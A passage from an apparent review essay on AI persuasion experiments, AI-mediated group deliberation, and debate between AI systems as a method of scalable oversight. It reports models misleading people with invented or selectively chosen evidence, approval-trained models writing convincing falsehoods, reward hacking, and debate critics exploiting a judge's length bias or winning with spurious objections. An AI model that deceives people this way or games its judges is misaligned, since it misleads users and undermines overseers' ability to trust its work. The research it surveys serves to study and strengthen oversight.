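| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
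| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The models were allowed to invent evidence in every row except the third. One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and 99% sure after GPT-4o argued for the theory with made-up evidence. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, the participant was 10% sure.

This was an extreme case, but corrections worked for most people. In the first experiment, participants ended up about six points less convinced than before talking to any AI. That is encouraging, but outside an experiment a correction may not come right after a lie.

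Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it roughly two thirds less effective at misleading people. In about 15% of the conversations it didn't argue for the theory at all, and sometimes it argued against it. GPT-5.2 mostly did this without being told to be accurate, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points among people the model was supposed to convince.

But an AI can also mislead people with true statements. Even the conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the theory, by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and 5 in the third. Choosing which facts to mention is enough to explain this. Suppose there are twenty true and independent facts about whether a bypass will reduce traffic, ten on each side, and all equally strong. A resident who starts at 50% and hears all twenty should stay at 50%. If the AI mentions only the ten favourable facts, and each is 1.2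 times as likely if the bypass will reduce traffic as if it won't, a resident who assumes they are a fair sample will raise the odds to 1.2¹⁰, or about 6 to 1, and be 86% sure. Checking the ten facts wouldn't correct this mistake, because they are all true and the AI left out the other ten.

### More claims and more errors

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. A typical version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

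Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. The researchers estimate that training with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently in the later stages. The researchers also trained a program to predict which of a dozen possible replies would persuade someone most. It raised a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o.

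Giving the model personal information about its listener added less than one point. This is surprising because tailoring was supposed to be central to the conspiracy experiments, but people can state their own reasons during a conversation without anyone supplying them in advance.

The model was most persuasive when told to provide a lot of facts and evidence. This instruction produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across models and instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

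Most of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made the AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of features would move people by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. The average conversation contained about six claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

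The errors don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors more likely arise because a model asked for many facts runs short of good ones. To a listener, a false figure about hospital waiting times sounds the same as a true one. Someone who hears 22 statistics in nine minutes has to take most of them on trust, whereas every step of the solution to the card problem can be checked on the spot.

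AI can be more persuasive than even people who argue for a living. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues and prepare in advance. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to various groups of human persuaders.

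The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. In the conspiracy experiment, halving the AI's output did not detectably reduce its effect. The two results may be consistent, because the shortened conspiracy conversations still contained nearly 600 words from the AI, while the restricted AI in the debating experiment wrote only about 330. Perhaps a persuader needs enough room to answer the main objections, and anything beyond that matters less.

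If the side that makes more claims tends to win, people who judge AI systems by their arguments have reason to worry. The participants in these experiments heard only one side, whereas in AI debate an opponent can at least point out what the other side got wrong or left out.

### Facts, policies and values

Immediately after a conversation, AI had moved policy opinions about as far as conspiracy beliefs, by an average of 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position. Support for politicians seems harder to shift. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied this during election campaigns. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the study's American experiment, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9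 points towards her.

The drop in conspiracy beliefs had not detectably shrunk after two months, whereas only 36% to 42% of the change in policy opinions remained after one month. The voters who met in Dallas also drifted back towards their old opinions. One possible reason for the difference is that a conspiracy theory often depends on a few specific claims, and someone who learns why the flag on the Moon seemed to wave has no reason to stop believing the explanation, whereas an opinion on fuel tax depends on many considerations, and people will hear the other side again within days. Nobody has tested this by following both kinds of belief in the same people.

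None of these experiments shows that AI changed anyone's values. A driver might come to support a higher fuel tax after learning how many children near main roads have asthma, while caring about children and money as much as before. In the British experiments, arguments that presented a policy in terms of moral values persuaded people less than arguments from a model simply told to be persuasive. So the conversations probably worked mainly by changing what people thought the facts were.

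The results are good evidence that reasons can change people's minds. Conspiracy believers changed their minds nearly three times as much when the AI could use evidence and reasoning as when it couldn't, and politeness or trust in machines wouldn't explain that difference. The effect wasn't limited to weakly held beliefs. Even when most of a participant's friends and family shared the theory, belief fell by about 7 points more after the GPT-5.2 conversations than in the control group. This counts against Kahneman's claim that people don't change their minds about anything that matters, although the beliefs that mattered most to people tended to change less.

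Most participants didn't come to agree with the AI. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, average belief fell from about 80 to 66, and only 23% of those who had thought their theory was probably true ended up thinking it was probably false. Participants also talked to the AI in private, with no audience to see them back down. The people who came to believe false theories were responding to reasons too, so being open to argument protects people only if the arguments are honest.

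### A statement that everyone can sign

An AI system can also mediate between people who disagree. The Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts statements that a divided group might endorse. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Science* in 2024.

In one AI mediation system, each member of a group writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The members criticise the most promising draft, and the system revises it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The statements also included dissenting views as well as the majority's.

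Suppose some parents want to close the road outside a school to cars, and some shopkeepers want to keep it open. Both groups might endorse a statement that children should be able to walk to school safely and that customers should be able to reach the shops. The statement may fairly summarize what they share, and it could make the next meeting friendlier, but it wouldn't resolve their dispute over whether to close the road.

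Tessler and colleagues found that participants often changed their own views afterwards and moved closer together. This convergence could have come from good reasons in the other members' opinions or from seeing what the group was willing to accept. The system wasn't designed to supply new evidence. As *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out, it only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. If the shopkeepers wrongly believe that most of their customers come by car, a statement can win their support without correcting that belief.

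Some critics think endorsement is the wrong goal. Volpe, for example, argues that Habermas never meant discussion to be organised around reaching consensus. A system that searches for the most acceptable wording may also choose a vague sentence over a clear one, because people have less to object to in it.

Later work has mostly considered where such a system might be useful. A weekend event can let a few hundred people discuss an issue carefully, but not a whole country. An AI mediator could combine the opinions of thousands, though *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants would still have to keep reading and replying. It suggests that AI representatives could deliberate for them. That would save time, but people who hadn't followed the discussion would have no new reasons to change their minds.

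*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) proposes a more modest use, in which the system writes down what a group agrees on and what it still disputes, as an agenda for the next discussion or a vote. For the parents and shopkeepers, the statement might read: "We agree that the crossing is dangerous. We disagree about whether closing the road would cost the shops more than a tenth of their trade." Fewer people might be happy to sign this statement, but they could test the disputed claim by closing the road for a month and measuring the shops' takings.

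## People who judge debates between AI systems

The parents and shopkeepers had a simple way to test their disputed claim, but people who rely on an AI system's work often don't. Suppose a water company asks an AI system to rewrite the software that controls a dam. The engineers can't follow all of the new code, and running it to find mistakes could flood the valley. They could ask the system why its code is safe, but AI systems in the persuasion experiments changed opinions most by making more claims than listeners could check.

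Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system that is better at a task than its supervisors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out that people can judge some work they couldn't do themselves, such as a simulated robot's backflip. On harder tasks, a flaw may be too subtle for people to notice even after they hear the result explained. The paper proposes having a second AI system look for such flaws.

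### How the game works

In the simplest version of AI debate, two systems compete to convince a person:

1. Both systems receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains exactly as much reward as the loser loses.

Debate is mainly a way to train AI systems. Over many debates, a system should learn to give answers that it can defend against a capable opponent. People can then use its answers without holding a debate each time.

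Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea by counting prime numbers. In a small version of their example, the judge can check whether one number is prime but has no time to go through a list. Alice, an AI system, says there are seven primes from 1 to 16. There are six, and Bob, the other system, says she is wrong. Alice then has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes. They repeat this until one number is left, which the judge can check.

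| Range in dispute | Alice's count for each half | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9 to 16 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13 to 16 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15 to 16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge finds that 15 is divisible by 3, so Bob wins. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but her counts for the two halves must add up to her total, so at least one of them would always have been wrong. With a million numbers, the debate would take only 20 rounds, and the judge would still check just one number. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no half with a false count to choose.

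Suppose a judge uses a quick procedure to accept or reject claims. If Alice speaks alone, she can prove a claim when there is some statement she can make that leads the procedure to accept it. If Bob can reply, she needs a statement that leads the procedure to accept the claim whatever he says. Each further turn lets the judge settle harder questions. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect players, a quick judge could settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE, which includes finding the best move in many board games. They call this an analogy, since people aren't algorithms and real AI systems don't play perfectly.

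Most questions are harder to divide into parts than a list of numbers. In another of the paper's examples, two AI systems debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate doesn't cover beaches or the price of flights. But if both systems play well, the judge can assume that each chose its strongest argument, and therefore that a different debate would have ended the same way.

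The proposal assumes that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". This follows from arithmetic in the game with primes, but for other subjects it is a guess about people and the arguments available to them. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate? (2019)* warns that a compelling lie may beat the right answer when the question is which restaurant to visit or which immigration policy is better.

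In 2018 the researchers could test the idea only on a toy problem. A simple program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing AI systems chose the pixels. The systems had to choose real pixels from the image, though their choices could be misleading.

### Whether people are good enough judges

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argue that much of the uncertainty about debate concerns people, and call for psychological experiments. A biased judge who is willing to listen may do better after an honest debater points out the bias, but a judge who enjoys hearing that they were right will reward the debater who says so, and training will then produce systems that are good at saying it. Debate would therefore amplify judges' strengths and weaknesses. Irving and Askell suspect that debate may lead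 judges towards the truth if their ability is above some threshold and away from it otherwise, but they didn't know whether people are above that threshold.

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) proposed testing how well people judge debates between AI systems by having people play the debaters, since AI systems were then too weak. The experimenters would need to know the right answer, the debaters would need to know more than the judge, and the judge would need some way to check what the debaters said. For example, if both debaters saw a coin land and the judge didn't, the judge couldn't work out from their debate whether it was heads.

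In one of the researchers' informal trials, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a non-specialist judge, who sided with the expert who was lying. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert didn't realise this, so never corrected the mistake. In the next, the researchers let a judge ask questions. They also hoped that some people would turn out to be "superjudges", as some amateurs had turned out to be superforecasters.

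### Debates about a hidden story

The experiments from 2022 to 2024 are now dated because the debaters were people or much older AI systems. In most of them, judges answered questions about a science fiction story of several thousand words that only the debaters could read in full. Nobody could know the answer beforehand, and the debaters could quote the story, which gave the judge evidence to check.

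The first experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers produced a short argument for a right answer and another for a wrong one, with quotations from a story. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to look at the story and the arguments. The quotations made them more accurate, but the arguments did not improve accuracy further. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), gave judges more time and added a rebuttal of each argument. Judges who saw the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only the quotations and the story. These judges could search the story themselves, so spending time on a misleading argument may have hurt their accuracy more than it would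 for someone who had only the arguments.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from judges completely. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debating team. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge talked to a single expert, who had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to argue for. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

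The judges also stated how sure they were, and the researchers scored them by

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they gave the right answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. Someone who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Judges of debates averaged −0.89 and judges of human consultants averaged −1.24, so the second group would have scored better by refusing to take a view. They were usually right, but someone who is 95% sure of a wrong answer loses more than four points.

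When GPT-4 replaced the students, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. This was partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Debate did have an advantage with better models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the one most likely to convince a judge.

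| Debaters or consultants | Judges | Right without help | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students and researchers (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

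Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the systems were. More persuasive consultants made AI judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate, because the added skill helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. The 2018 proposal relies on this pattern, but the pattern may depend on the quotations, which judges could trust completely because a computer checked them.

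Some of the benefit of debate comes from hearing both sides, even if they never respond to each other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained AI debaters and compared debate with arguments from one consultant or from two who argued separately for opposite answers. On hard questions, the AI judge was right 56.7% of the time with one consultant, 62.0% with two and 65.7% with a debate. On easy questions, the judge was as accurate with two consultants as with a debate. So rebuttals seem to matter most on hard questions, and even there they account for less than half of the gain over a single consultant.

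### Questions where nothing is hidden

A person who supervises an advanced AI system may have the same documents as the system but understand them less well. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested a situation closer to this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker AI models as judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images.

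Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but the researchers considered consultancy easy to beat because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time. They also compared debate with a judge who answered the question alone. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and it gave a small advantage or none on the other tasks.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a similar limit with newer models. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This means that a debate between two systems can only bring out what at least one of them already knows.

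### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, instead of obscure science fiction stories, about which nobody has a strong prior opinion. They recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Each person judged several claims, in sessions of about 11 minutes, after hearing either two copies of GPT-4o argue opposite sides or one copy argue a randomly chosen side.

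| Judges | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The paper's finding that mainstream judges benefited most, by 15.2 points, comes from comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser addresses the judge. Debate itself helped both groups by about seven points. The gains over consultancy differed because the single adviser misled the mainstream judges but not, on average, the sceptics.

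These results are encouraging, since judges could learn from a debate without giving up their general outlook. But they have limited relevance to deep disagreement, because the two groups were almost equally accurate to begin with, so their general views can't have determined many of their answers. Judges could also still disagree often after a debate. If the groups' mistakes were unrelated, a mainstream judge and a sceptic would give the same verdict on about 53% of claims before a debate and 58% after it.

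*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial with people, which used newer debaters. The researchers recruited 507 people for five experiments on unfamiliar science and technology. One topic was supersonic aircraft. Someone who wrongly believes these aircraft never existed will probably also think that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research on them. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges started with the wrong general belief. Each person judged one dispute, argued by copies of Claude Opus 4.5 in turns of at most 100 words.

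After a debate, the share of people who chose the right statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With one consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. So people who judged debates corrected their views, but they ended only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the rise may also be regression to the mean, because they happened to start well below 50%.

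In another of the experiments, people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. 58.4% of their answers were right, compared with 50.6% on the question before the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

Combining judges' votes helped more than having the judges talk. When the researchers pooled votes in groups and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve judges' accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). Judges who were at least 85% confident were right three quarters of the time, but they made up only 28% of the judges. A supervisor could rely on the confident judges' verdicts and look for other evidence in the remaining cases.

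Debate would be much cheaper if AI models could judge it as well as people do. In the COVID-19 study, copies of GPT-4o that received the participants' backgrounds and opinions were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants. In the 2026 results, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger judges probably knew most of the facts already, so they had less to learn from debate than people did. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and no specialist checked them, which adds some doubt about all of these figures.

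### One adviser and no opponent

When someone asks a chatbot a question and reads its reasons, nobody argues for the other side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that this situation has the same structure as consultancy. Evidence on consultancy is therefore also evidence about oversight through explanation, in which people check an AI system by judging the reasons it gives.

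Explanations can lead people to accept wrong answers. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied people who worked with an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's advice, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't make the pair more accurate. Training a model on people's approval can make this worse. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that a model trained this way can learn to write convincing answers that are false.

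The COVID-19 study measured this from the judge's perspective. Its consultants argued for a randomly chosen answer, so the sessions fall into four kinds.

| Judge's first answer | What the consultant argued for | Judges who ended with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 74.7% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 18.9% |

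A misleading consultant persuaded about half of the judges who had the correct answer to abandon it. An honest one persuaded three quarters of the mistaken judges to switch to the correct answer, so people could tell good arguments from bad to some extent. Across all sessions, judges ended up right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong.

These two figures allow a rough estimate of how people would do with a more reliable adviser. If it were right 90% of the time and people reacted in the same way, they would be right in about 79% of cases (0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 37%). That is better than the 70% they achieved with debate, which they could match with an adviser that was right only about 70% of the time. But they would do better still by accepting everything the 90% adviser said, because by this calculation they would otherwise reject more good answers than bad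 ones.

The calculation is only a guide, because people would probably behave differently if they knew how reliable the adviser was. It does show that the choice of comparison matters, since debate looks much better than an adviser who is wrong half the time but might look worse than an ordinary chatbot that is usually right. Debate's supporters mainly worry about a different case, in which the AI system is usually right but nobody can tell when it isn't.

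Earlier work had more encouraging results with a single assistant. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who chatted with an unreliable model answered difficult questions better than either the model or the people alone. The model wasn't told to defend a wrong answer.

However, an AI system can mislead people without such instructions when it is mistaken. Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 by letting the consultant choose which answer to defend. AI judges found it equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judges rejected wrong answers much more often, though they also rejected a few more right ones.

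How sides are chosen also affects what debate experiments measure. An AI system that has to defend a false answer isn't lying if it thinks the answer is true, so the claim that lies are easy to refute doesn't apply. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that such a system may argue as well as its honest opponent.

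### Training against a critic

All the experiments with people so far have tested debate as a way to inform a judge, but the 2018 proposal was to use the judge's verdicts to train AI systems. A judge who does fairly well on today's arguments may do badly once a system has practised against that judge thousands of times. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system learns to exploit mistakes in its reward.

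In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge never saw the answer key, which the researchers used only to measure the results. Without debate, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether it was right. As training went on, the judge's ratings rose while the solutions got worse. When a critic argued against each solution before the judge decided, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

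At its best, the model trained with a critic solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% for the model trained without one. A model trained on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the last two. The stability matters more than the two extra points because, without an answer key, nobody would know when the solutions had started to get worse and training should stop.

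The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long answers. In early runs its criticisms grew longer, and the judge sided with it almost every time. The researchers fixed this by limiting the critic to 150 words. They think debaters will probably exploit a judge in this way unless someone restricts them, and they admit that a short limit also prevents good criticisms. In a similar study by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton's team could see what was happening because they knew the correct answers, but on a question with no known answer, nobody could tell a dishonest critic's wins from an honest critic's by looking at the results.

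### A flaw that neither side can find

Bob won the game with primes because he could tell which half of the range contained the mistake. After a project in which people practised debating, Barnes and Christiano described arguments in which a debater can't tell which part contains the mistake (*Debate update*, 2020).

Suppose Alice says a bridge is safe and supports this with 100 calculations, each of which would take years to check. One of them is wrong, and even Alice doesn't know which. Bob may know that the bridge is unsafe because he has seen a similar one collapse. But the rules of the debate require him to point out the wrong calculation, and he has a 1% chance of guessing it. Unlike Scholze and Stix, who could name the step they rejected in Mochizuki's proof, Bob can only say that there is a mistake somewhere.

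Suppose a debater says that one of 100 calculations is wrong but can't say which. The judge can't simply believe him, because he could say the same if all 100 were correct. If the judge accepts every long argument in which nobody finds a flaw, dishonest debaters will learn to write long arguments with hidden flaws. If the judge rejects them all, honest debaters can't use long arguments even when the truth requires one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Better judges wouldn't solve it, because even the debaters can't find the flaw.

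*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes different rules. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into steps. Bob, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true instead of having to say which one is false. Alice then chooses an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and they continue with that step.

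In the bridge example, Bob could give each step a 99% chance of being correct. Alice doesn't know which calculation is wrong, so she can't find an estimate that is badly off. If the steps are independent, Bob's estimates give only a 37% chance that all 100 are correct (0.99¹⁰⁰). That isn't enough to call the bridge safe, so Alice gains nothing by hiding the mistake from herself.

But an honest Alice with 100 correct calculations might get the same 99% from Bob and lose. The proof avoids this by assuming that a true claim has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the estimates are slightly off. A chain of 100 steps that all have to hold isn't stable, but an argument that the bridge is safe because it passed several separate load tests might be, since a small doubt about one test would hardly matter.

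The result removes one reason for thinking that debate must fail in principle. But it is a theorem about idealised players, so it doesn't show that people could follow such a debate, or that training would produce debaters who play this way. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

### A verdict without an agreement

Supporters of debate between AI systems can argue that it could settle a question even if neither system concedes, as rival scientists seldom do after years of joint work. The aim is for a judge with no stake in the answer to reach the right verdict, much as a barrister tries to persuade the jury rather than the opposing barrister. If Alice claims that 15 is prime, a judge who can divide by 3 can reject the claim whether or not Alice admits she is wrong.

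Given this reply, much of the evidence about stubborn opponents is less relevant. The reply also fits Kahneman's view that bystanders learn from a dispute even if the opponents don't. But it makes the outcome depend on the judge, and the people who judged claims about COVID-19 and supersonic aircraft already had beliefs of their own. They were more accurate after a debate, but many were still wrong.

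Supporters expect better results from better judges and debaters. In 46% of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round. The better half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time, so selection as well as practice could reduce such mistakes. But dishonest debaters would also improve with practice, and it is hard to know whether the students assigned wrong answers had found the best ways to defend them. Elasky and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which debate did better than three other ways of supervising a stronger system, but all four worked less well as that system grew stronger.

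Training can also work when the judge is sometimes wrong, as long as the mistakes are random. If the honest debater wins 70% of debates, training rewards honesty on average. But if judges reliably fall for one type of argument, a system will learn to use that argument whenever it can, even if the honest debater wins 70% of debates overall. This is why the long criticisms in the mathematics experiment are worrying, even though a word limit stopped them.

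Some supporters hope for more than a correct verdict. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman describes the aim as having a person fully understand why an answer is correct and hardly have to defer to the AI system. The judge in the game with primes doesn't fully meet that aim. She knows Alice's total was wrong because 15 isn't prime, but she hasn't counted the primes herself, and she trusts Bob's number only because Alice would have attacked it if she could.

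Questions of value may have no correct verdict. Irving and Askell expect people to keep disagreeing about some of them however well they reason. They would consider an AI system safe if it recognised such a question and either chose an action that was reasonable on every view of it or left the decision to further discussion among people. They admit that waiting isn't always possible, as when a car's brakes fail and the driver has to swerve. The engineers at the dam have more time, and can keep the old software running while they look for a better way to check its replacement.
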